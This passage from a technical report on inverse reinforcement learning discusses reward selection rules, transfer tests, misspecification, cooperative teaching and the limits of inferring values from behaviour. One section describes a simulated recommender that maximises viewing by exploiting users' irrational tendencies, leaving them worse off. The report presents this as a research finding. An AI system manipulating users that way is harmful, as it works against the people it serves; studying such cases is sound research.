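Predicting what the student would do in a different environment requires a reward, so a clone is no use for this. Many rewards fit the record, and choosing one requires a rule. Hao and colleagues note that the reward to transfer isn't defined until someone fixes a normalisation.

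To compare the rules, suppose the learner has been told that resting leads to $y$ and that all four rewards lie between −1 and 1. The learner can then infer from the record only that studying is at least as good as resting.

Maximum margin picks the reward that makes the expert's action better than the alternatives by as much as possible. Here it gives 1 to studying and to $x$, and −1 to resting and to $y$. The record determines which of each pair gets the 1, and the assumed limits of −1 and 1 determine the size of the gap. Lazzati and Metelli regard maximum margin as a heuristic justified mainly for imitation.

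Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes a softmax expert and picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. If studying is better by $g$, the log-probability of studying at a temperature of 1 is $-\log(1+e^{-g})$, which keeps rising as $g$ grows. For a student who never rests, the method would increase $g$ to infinity, so the limits again determine the answer, which is the same reward as before. A softmax expert's action frequencies would have determined $g$, but a deterministic expert's frequencies are all 100% or 0%.

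A Bayesian learner starts from a prior distribution over rewards and discards those that don't fit the demonstrations. If every combination of four numbers between −1 and 1 is equally likely at first, the average of the remaining rewards is 0.23 for studying and $x$, and −0.23 for resting and $y$. This is the same reward again, on a smaller scale. The agreement comes from the symmetry of this small problem and doesn't mean the reward is right.

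The full posterior distribution is more informative than the average. Before seeing the record, the learner assigns a 50% probability to the student finding rest more pleasant than study. Afterwards it assigns 25%, so the student's true tastes are still quite possible.

One can also choose a policy for the new environment without inferring the reward, by limiting the worst possible loss. Suppose resting now leads to $x$ as well. Studying could lose 2 if the student would much rather rest, and resting could lose 2 if the student loves studying. The safest policy is to toss a coin, so the record was worthless by this criterion. Lazzati and Metelli call such methods potentially too conservative and generally hard to compute.

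### Pessimism about what the record leaves out

In practice the learner often doesn't know where resting leads. Offline methods handle this by penalising actions with little data, as Zhao and colleagues' algorithm does. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, add this kind of pessimism to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They estimate a transition model from a separate dataset, subtract a penalty wherever the model's predictions are uncertain, and look for the reward that best explains the expert's choices in the penalised environment.

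The data determine where the model is uncertain, and the rule penalizes that uncertainty. This is sensible for an agent that has to act, but the penalty can account for behavior that the reward was supposed to explain. If resting carries a penalty of 5, a softmax student with a temperature of 1 and a reward of zero everywhere would already study 99.3% of the time. The learner would then have almost no reason from the record to move the reward away from zero. In a new environment with good data on resting, the penalty would disappear, and so would most of the explanation for studying.

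### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli propose a different average, which they call a reward centroid. Total reward is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the agent collects them, so a policy's average performance over many candidate rewards equals its performance under the average reward. Averaging the candidate rewards and then planning once therefore finds the policy with the smallest average loss in a new environment.

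The result depends on the prior. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before the learner sees any data. They replace it with limits on the values of states and on the gaps between actions, adjusted so that every deterministic policy is equally likely.

The formula for feasible rewards shows what the average then looks like. The terms in $V$ can be positive or negative, and they average out to zero. The gap $G$ for an untried action now lies between 0 and some limit $C$, so that action is left with $-C/2$ on average, and the expert's action with 0. After rescaling, the centroid is

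$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert takes } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if the expert takes another action in } s,\\ 1/A & \text{if the expert never visits } s, \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. In an unvisited state, each action has a chance of $1/A$ of being the one the expert would take.

So the average, or centroid, of all the rewards that explain the demonstrations gives reward for copying the expert. It doesn't depend on where untried actions lead, which makes it easy to estimate offline. To find it exactly with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner needs at most $\log(m/\delta)/p_{\min}$ trajectories, where $m$ is the number of states the expert visits and $p_{\min}$ is the chance that a trajectory includes the least-visited one. With 10 such states, a $p_{\min}$ of 1% and 95% confidence, that is about 530 trajectories. An agent that plans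 with the centroid in the original environment is also optimal under the expert's true reward.

The centroid contains no preference for $x$, because the students who want $x$ and the students who dread it cancel out, whereas the uniform prior did produce one. Both priors are meant to express ignorance and both fit the record equally well, yet they give different answers about whether the student cares where studying leads.

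Lazzati and Metelli present their prior as a mathematical device, not as a belief about the expert. In their simulations, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid could move in any of four directions or stay put. The deterministic expert went right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, the directions were reversed, so "left" moved the agent right.

The agent trained on the centroid tried to replay the expert's actions, much like a policy designed to match the expert's behaviour as closely as possible. The main difference was that the centroid counts every visited state equally, while the matching policy gives more weight to states the expert visited more often. Replaying the actions suits an expert who likes pressing "right", but not one who wanted to reach a square on the right-hand side. The simulations compared the centroid with the expert's behaviour and not with a known reward,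 so they don't test which of these two experts it would serve.

### Grading rewards

In the 2025 paper by Lazzati and colleagues, the aim is to grade candidate rewards by the expert's shortfall, instead of choosing one:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r) = J^*(r;p) - J(\pi^E;p,r),$$

where $J^*$ is the best total that any policy can achieve. The feasible set consists of the rewards with a grade of zero. In the paper's example, someone who could have had a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup isn't feasible, but its grade is only 0.01. If the muffin were worth 0, the grade would be 1.

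The user sets a threshold and accepts every reward whose grade is below it. If the estimated grades are accurate to within $\epsilon$, only rewards with grades within $\epsilon$ of the threshold can be wrongly accepted or rejected. For an expert known to fall short by an amount between $L$ and $U$, the grade is the distance between that interval and the expert's shortfall under the reward.

Grades are also easier to learn than the feasible set in large problems. Suppose there are $S$ equally likely states and one stage, and the learner knows that in every state the first action earns $\theta$ and the second earns 0. If the expert always takes the first action, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only $\theta = 0$ is feasible, so the learner must see every state to be sure of the feasible set. But the expert's choice in that one state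 changes the grade of $\theta = 1$ only from 0 to $1/S$. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if rewards and transitions are built from $d$ known features and the learner can explore the environment, about $H^3 d\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ expert trajectories are enough, however many states there are.

Offline, the learner can find only a reward's best and worst grades over the consistent environments. These are 0 and 2 for the true reward, as before, and 0 and 1 for its exact opposite, so the opposite reward has the better worst-case grade.

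The grade also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing a reward by 100 divides its grade by 100, so a threshold means little unless the candidate rewards are on comparable scales.

A good grade also doesn't make a reward safe to train on. An agent trained on the reward with a grade of 0.01 will eat the cake, which the expert might hate. Lazzati and colleagues observe that swapping the cake and the soup leaves the grade unchanged, which they consider reasonable because the demonstration contains no information about either.

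### What a high score shows

Published tests of reward-learning methods often measure how well the resulting agent performs in the environment where the expert acted. Zeng and colleagues (2023), for example, did this with three simulated robots, 5,000 expert demonstrations and extra transitions of varying quality. The table gives average returns for the case where the extra data best covered the expert's behaviour.

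| Robot | Reward learning | Behavioural cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,231 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | 4,201 | 2,329 | 5,384 |

Reward learning beat cloning in eight of the nine combinations of robot and extra data. The exception was the hopper with medium-quality data, where cloning scored 2,801 and reward learning scored 2,453. But cloning used only the expert's demonstrations, while reward learning also used the extra transitions to learn the robots' physics. The gain may come from the additional data as much as from having a reward.

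The theory behind the method has the same limit as the scores. Zeng and colleagues prove that the learned policy is close to the expert's on the expert's own states if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and there are enough transitions for the state-action pairs the expert visits. They call this a guarantee for the reward estimate, but the theorem is about the likelihood of the expert's actions, which can be the same under very different rewards.

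A high return can't show that the learner has found the expert's reward, because every reward that makes the expert's actions strictly best leads to the same behaviour in that environment. In the student's problem, an agent trained on 0 for studying and −1 for resting gets a perfect score, and so does an agent that values $x$ at 300.

Zeng and colleagues used a reward learned with one dataset to label the transitions in another, then trained a new agent on the relabelled data. The agent performed about as well as before, so the reward was useful beyond the data that produced it. But the robot, its physics and its task had not changed, and a reward that is merely high for expert behaviour might pass this test too.

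### Changing the environment

A better test is to change where the actions lead and compare the agent's choice with the true student's. The table shows two such changes. In one environment, studying and resting both lead to $x$. In the other, the destinations are swapped, so studying leads to $y$ and resting leads to $x$.

| What the learner uses | Both lead to $x$ | Destinations swapped |
|---|---|---|
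| True reward | rest | rest |
| Cloned policy | study | study |
| Certified reward that copies the behaviour | study | study |
| Certified reward for a student who wants $x$ and dislikes resting | study | rest |
| Maximum margin, maximum entropy or uniform prior | study | undecided |
| Reward centroid | study | study |
| Smallest worst-case loss | toss a coin | toss a coin |

When both actions lead to $x$, every agent that studies loses 2 under the true student's reward, and choosing a different certified reward does not prevent this. By Proposition 8.1, every certified reward gives studying at least as much immediate reward as resting. Since the two actions have the same consequences, only the immediate reward can make one better than the other. Studying is therefore optimal under every certified reward, and it is also what the clone does.

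Reward learning can do better than cloning in the swapped environment. A certified reward that includes a preference for $x$ leads to the right choice, while the clone keeps studying without any benefit. But the reward without that preference is certified by the same record, so reward learning succeeds only if the selection rule picks the one that includes it.

Larger simulations show a similar pattern. Tran and colleagues, whose method pools softmax agents, tested how well learned rewards transfer in a simulated recommender system. They gradually removed each agent's favourite genre from the recommendations, which pushed the agents towards choices they had rarely made before.

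When the environment did not change, behavioural cloning and a reward-learning method called IQ-Learn were competitive with the pooled method. Cloning did worse as the change grew. For every additional 10% of time spent in situations missing from an agent's own record, IQ-Learn's return fell by about 17 percentage points, and that of GenPQR, another reward-learning method, fell by about 18. The pooled method's return showed no clear decline. It used other agents' behaviour in those situations and a known average reward in every state.

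This would have been hard to predict from the ranking at zero change. Tran and colleagues also found that some changes don't make useful tests. In their driving and navigation environments, ordinary trajectories already showed the features that mattered for the reward, and plausible changes to the dynamics didn't push the agents far enough from familiar situations.

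## What follows for learning human values from observed behaviour?

Some researchers hope that a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest version of this idea, in which a robot observes people, infers their reward function and acts on it. (The robot shouldn't adopt the reward as its own. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot should help that person get coffee, and not start wanting coffee itself.)

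The negative result assumes a fixed record from a single environment and an expert who chooses optimally and always takes the same action in a given state. It applies to learning human values from observed behaviour only as far as these assumptions hold for people.

### How well do people fit the assumptions?

A shop's sales data and a hospital's files are fixed records, and a learner usually can't ask the people in them questions. A machine that works alongside people can ask questions and try things out, so whether the offline assumption holds depends on how the data are collected.

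People also live in different environments, with different incomes, laws and families, and these change over a lifetime. As with the student who faces a new rule, a learner can infer something about the reward from such changes if it knows which options were available and if people's tastes stayed the same.

The least realistic assumption is that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. One student studies while another goes to a party, and next week they may do the reverse. Children try things to see what happens. A record of many people's behaviour therefore contains many actions that a single deterministic expert would never take, along with their consequences. Proposition 8.1 then no longer restricts the rewards for those actions.

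The result carries over best to habits and norms that nearly everyone follows. For example, parents collect their young children from school. A learner that saw only this behaviour could certify a reward under which parents enjoy standing at the school gate. The data don't show what happens to a child nobody collects, so the learner could not certify a reward under which parents would rather be elsewhere but go for the children's sake.

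In practice, the learner would probably know from other sources that leaving a small child alone is dangerous, so it could certify the ordinary explanation. It still wouldn't know how much parents care, since they would behave the same way if they cared ten times as much. The rare cases where parents do leave a small child alone don't help much, because models of random choice disagree most about rare actions, so behaviour may reveal least about how strongly people hold their firmest values.

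This matters more if a capable AI can offer people options that no record covers. Suppose machines could do everybody's work while people kept their pay. Whether people would welcome this depends on whether they work only for the money or also for companionship and the sense of being useful. If a record contained only people who work, every reward certified from it would make it optimal for them to keep working, just as every certified reward makes it optimal for the student to keep studying when both actions lead to $x$. Real records also include pensioners and lottery winners, who provide some evidence, but a pensioner's choices may be a poor guide to those of a thirty-year-old in an economy where nobody needs a job.

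Dropping the assumption that people choose optimally can make the learner's problem harder. If a student studies out of habit, or because of a false belief about the exam, the behaviour doesn't even show that studying is at least as good for the student as resting. The learner can use mistakes to infer how much better one action is than another, as it can with a softmax expert, but only if it knows how the mistakes depend on the reward.

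### Inferring values and mistakes together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that, unlike the offline learner, knows the environment completely and knows what the person would do in every state. It doesn't know the person's planner, which is the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner could be perfectly rational, short-sighted or anything else, so the learner has to infer both a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R)$ is the observed policy.

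Without further assumptions, every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any reward there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, even if only one that ignores the reward. The following table shows four pairs of planner and reward that fit the student who always studies, even when the learner is given the state that resting leads to.

| Planner | Reward | The student on this account |
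|---|---|---|
| Rational | The true reward | wants $x$ and puts up with studying |
| Greedy (looks only at the immediate reward) | 1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | likes studying and never thinks ahead |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | studies but doesn't care about anything |
| Anti-rational (always does the worst thing) | The opposite of the true reward | likes studying, dreads $x$ and always acts against these wishes |

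The reward in the second row restates the behaviour, and for any expert, the data are enough to show that such a reward fits. (The earlier version used 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which differs only by a constant.) The greedy planner is fully rational here, because no plan could collect more than 1 per stage. A learner that only accepts rational planners would therefore still have to accept this pair of planner and reward, even if it knew where resting leads.

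The ambiguity in the last row is worse than any in the offline problem. A learner that assumes the student is rational can rule out the opposite of the true reward once it finds out where resting leads, but it can't if the student might be anti-rational. Observing more environments doesn't help, because an anti-rational student with the opposite reward would start resting in exactly the same environments as the true student. Action frequencies don't help either. If the true student studies 73.1% of the time, so does a student who has the opposite reward and follows the same formula with the sign reversed, taking worse actions more often.

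Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy such a learner follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. For example, the coin toss from the previous section can still lose 1, which is half of what the wrong action can lose.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument that this fails has three steps:

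1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. With one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", its program outputs the person's policy.
2. A second short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
3. The degenerate pair's program is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

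A pair and its opposite differ only by two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, so they are about equally complex.

Small differences in program length can still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every additional bit. If the minus signs took ten bits, the longer pair would be about a thousand times less likely. But this would help only if the shorter program were the correct one, which nothing guarantees. The argument also assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. One could design a language that gives the correct pair the shortest program, but only by already knowing which pair is correct.

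Armstrong and Mindermann believe that any pair most of us would call reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. An exact description of someone's biases contains a lot of information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the behaviour alone may not determine a reasonable pair. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture, but the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

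### When the model of people is slightly wrong

Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming a planner, usually softmax, though nobody believes the assumption is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an approximately correct planner does not, in general, guarantee an approximately correct reward. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order.

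Their first result is that, for any planner that responds continuously to the reward, as softmax does, a tiny error in the observed policy can change the inferred reward by almost the maximum possible amount. For example, at a temperature of 1, a student who studies 50.25% of the time prefers studying by 0.01, and one who studies 49.75% of the time prefers resting by 0.01. The two rewards rank the actions in opposite order, although in this environment the student loses very little by choosing the worse action.

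The second result concerns the discount factor. If the learner's value is wrong by any amount, however small, the error in the reward can be at least 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. Suppose the student counts stage 2 rewards at 90% of their value and the learner assumes 91%. The student studies 73.1% of the time, so the learner looks for a reward that makes studying better by 1. One possibility is −909 for studying, 1,000 for $x$, and 0 for resting and $y$, because

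$$-909 + 0.91 \times 1{,}000 = 1.$$

But at the correct 90%, this reward makes studying worse than resting by 9. An error of one percentage point has reversed the recommendation.

The example depends on huge rewards that nearly cancel. If the learner knew that all rewards were between −10 and 10, $x$ and $y$ could differ by at most 20, and the same error would change the advantage of studying by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the reward as a possible way around their results, but warn that the true reward has to satisfy the restrictions.

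Such limits don't protect a learner that observes a deterministic expert. A reward of −0.905 for studying and 1 for $x$ makes studying better by 0.005 at 91% and worse by 0.005 at 90%. Even an advantage that small is consistent with a student always studying.

A similar result holds for the transition model when rewards can depend on where the agent lands. The undetectable bonus and penalty of $k$ from the earlier example cancel only if studying leads to $x$ and $y$ equally often. If it leads to $x$ 51% of the time, they add up to $0.02k$ on average, which could be any number because $k$ is arbitrary. Using the wrong temperature does no harm, because it only changes the units of the reward.

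These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller. But in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate point out that most methods assume exponential discounting, with the same discount factor at every step, while behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic. A method that learns from people may therefore assume the wrong form of discounting as well as the wrong discount factor.

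### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning human values is hopeless. People routinely judge what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone can't supply them.

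Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than matters of taste. They think writing out a complete list would be prohibitively complex.

They also simulated what can happen without such assumptions. A service recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Five features of a video appeal to the user's preferences, and another five, such as cliffhangers, exploit irrational tendencies. When a system with complete information about the users maximised viewing, they finished about 77% of the videos but would have been better off doing something else. When a system recommended the video each user would like best, they finished only 46% and were better off for watching.

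The researchers chose the formulas behind these numbers, so the simulation doesn't measure how harmful real recommendations are. But in their formula, preferences and irrational tendencies affect viewing in exactly the same way, so no amount of viewing data could show which five features are the preferences, and someone would have to label them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more general assumption called resource rationality. On this view, many apparent irrationalities come from using limited time and attention sensibly. People act out of habit, for example, because planning every action would take too long. A learner could then give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer.

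This assumption makes the anti-rational student implausible, because finding the worst action takes as much thought as finding the best one. It may not exclude the greedy student, who hardly has to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that resource rationality may avoid the problem.

### Comparisons and questions

A learner can also ask people which of two courses of events they prefer. Skalse and colleagues worked out what the learner could infer from unlimited answers. In the table, "noisy" means that people choose each option with a probability given by the softmax of the two options' total rewards, at a temperature the learner knows.

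| Data | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping, with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | The scale, and in some environments much more |
| Choices between gambles over complete trajectories | The same shaping as in the first row, and the scale |

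(None of these data reveal rewards for transitions that cannot occur, and comparisons that always begin at the start miss those that can't be reached from there.)

Comparing parts of trajectories is more informative than comparing complete ones because it separates the present from the future. The student's problem has only two complete trajectories, with totals of 2 and 1, so comparing them reveals only the difference of 1. But one can also ask how a session of studying compares with a session of resting, or a day in $x$ with a day in $y$. The answers show that resting is 2 more pleasant than studying and that $x$ is worth 3 more than $y$, which the student's choices in one environment cannot reveal.

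As with softmax experts, we can infer the magnitudes only from the errors. A student who never makes a mistake ranks $x$ first, then studying followed by $x$, then resting, then $y$, and finally studying alone. The student obsessed with $x$ gives the same ranking, so error-free comparisons can't distinguish a value of 3 from a value of 300. Gambles could distinguish them. If both students were offered a gamble between $x$ and $y$ in place of a rest, the true student would accept any chance of $x$ above 1 in 3, and the obsessed student would accept any chance above 1 in 300.

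All this assumes that people compare options by adding up the rewards within them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. In their example, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another avoids the crash but gets scraped. The first has lost no reward yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

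The two models lead to opposite answers about studying and resting. Resting is better by 2 when judged by immediate reward, but studying is better by 1 when judged by regret, because resting is a mistake. If the student answers by regret and the learner assumes immediate reward, the learner will conclude that studying is more pleasant than resting, and that $x$ and $y$ are equally good, since the student can't make a mistake in either. The learner has then inferred the reward of the student who enjoys studying and doesn't care where it leads, which is a shaped version of the true reward. So a learner can learn no more from answers based on regret than from a softmax expert's choices.

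Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based answers always identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, even when people make no errors. Answers based on total reward don't guarantee this. For example, if people compare only segments of equal length, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change any answer, but it can change the best behaviour. An agent that loses 1 per step hurries to its goal, while one that gains 1 per step stays away from it. In a delivery game with real participants, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the total-reward model and led to better policies.

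Questions can describe options nobody has tried, but the learner still needs a model of how the answers depend on values, just as it needed one for actions.

### People who teach

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them can choose actions that show it what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot about the reward, and the robot a reason to learn.

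In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49:

| The human makes | Value of the human's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
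| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 and gains more than 4. In the best joint solution, the human does this whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. This human is as deterministic as the student, and a choice among three actions carries at most 1.6 bits, but the human uses those bits to convey the information the robot needs.

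Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. The robot learned more accurate rewards and performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. The simulated teacher was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned. A real person might not know this. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later solved larger games of this kind and dropped the requirement that the human be rational.

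The original student could also teach, by resting once to show the learner where resting leads. This would reduce the student's reward by 1. But it requires someone willing to teach, and most existing records come from people who were simply going about their daily lives.

### Explanations in words

People also explain their behaviour. A student who says "I'd rather be resting, but I want to pass" gives a reason for studying that no number of trajectories could identify. Human writing is full of such explanations, and of judgements about other people's motives and mistakes, so it may contain many of the normative assumptions that nobody could list by hand.

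Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see language models as a promising source of information about concepts such as "helpful" or "honest", because people's decisions alone may contain too little of it. By learning to imitate text, a model may pick up what these words mean, including when people apply them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building this knowledge into more structured models of how people decide.

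Speech is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. A learner has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, and sometimes they don't. Gorman and Armstrong point out that people's stated preferences often fail to explain what they do. Still, assuming that speech is usually sincere seems much safer than assuming that every action is optimal, and a learner can check what people say against what they do.

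### Inferring the objectives of AI systems

Researchers now apply inverse reinforcement learning to AI systems too. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes it as a way to examine otherwise opaque reward models by reconstructing the objectives implicit in behaviour.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a simple version of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much a language model values different states. It represents each state by the model's internal activations and assumes that the model chooses actions by a softmax over the values of the states they lead to. It then finds the values that make the model's recorded actions most probable. The transitions are deterministic and known, so untried actions aren't a problem. But the estimated value of a state combines how much the agent likes the state itself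 with how much it likes what the state leads to later. The method also ignores how unpleasant the actions themselves are, as studying can be.

AI systems are easier to study than people in some ways. A researcher can run the same model thousands of times in as many environments as needed. A language model's choices also vary, because the program running it usually samples each word from the model's probabilities. The researcher must again assume that those probabilities reflect the values of the outcomes, as a softmax expert's do.

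Even an observer who can see an AI's reward may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients, and ask which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two causal models of the disease fit all the observations but imply different choices.

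Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so without any data, the difference the AI expects between the two treatments could be anything from −1 to 1. The data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, but that still doesn't determine which treatment the AI would choose. This result assumes that the AI has tried every treatment in every kind of situation. Bellot and colleagues explicitly rule out fully deterministic policies in the data, so an observer of a deterministic AI would know less.

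### Is there a reward to recover?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption, made throughout this report so far, that people's values are a reward function and that the difficulty lies in finding it. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as health, beauty or honesty, and that a single number leaves out why someone prefers one option to another. Without the reasons, it is hard to tell how the preference would extend to something new. For example, whether the student would rest under a new rule depends on why the student studies.

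People may also be unable to weigh some values against each other. Suppose someone has to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may find neither option better and yet not consider them equal. If the two were equal, adding a small payment to one would make it the better option, but here the person might still find neither better. A learner that sees the person emigrate will infer a preference, and one that sees many such people split evenly may infer that the options are equally good. A reward function can't represent two options that are not equal when neither is better.

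Other values don't fit the usual formalism because they depend on the past. Whether handing over money keeps a promise depends on what someone said last week, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express it unless the state includes that history. This objection seems less serious because one can add the history to the state, although the learner then has many more states to cover.

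In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 91% did not specify whose values they meant, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on maximising utility. They trace these habits to economic theories that infer what people want from what they choose, and argue that such theories describe idealised agents rather than real people or cultures.

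The percentages probably overstate how common these habits are across the field. All the papers cite at least one of four well-known works, three of which are about training AI on human preferences, so a high share of them were likely to use preferences and utility. The readers also disagreed in about a quarter of cases on whether a paper defined values. But even a much lower figure would mean that many researchers try to learn something they haven't described.

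If these critics are right, the negative result still holds, because it shows what a learner can't recover even from someone who does have a reward function. Their objection is a bigger problem for the positive results, because a softmax model will assign numbers to the choices of someone who is torn between two countries, and with only two options no one can tell from the data that the numbers are meaningless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For general-purpose assistants, they propose standards that the people affected would negotiate and agree on, which no one could infer from a record of behaviour.
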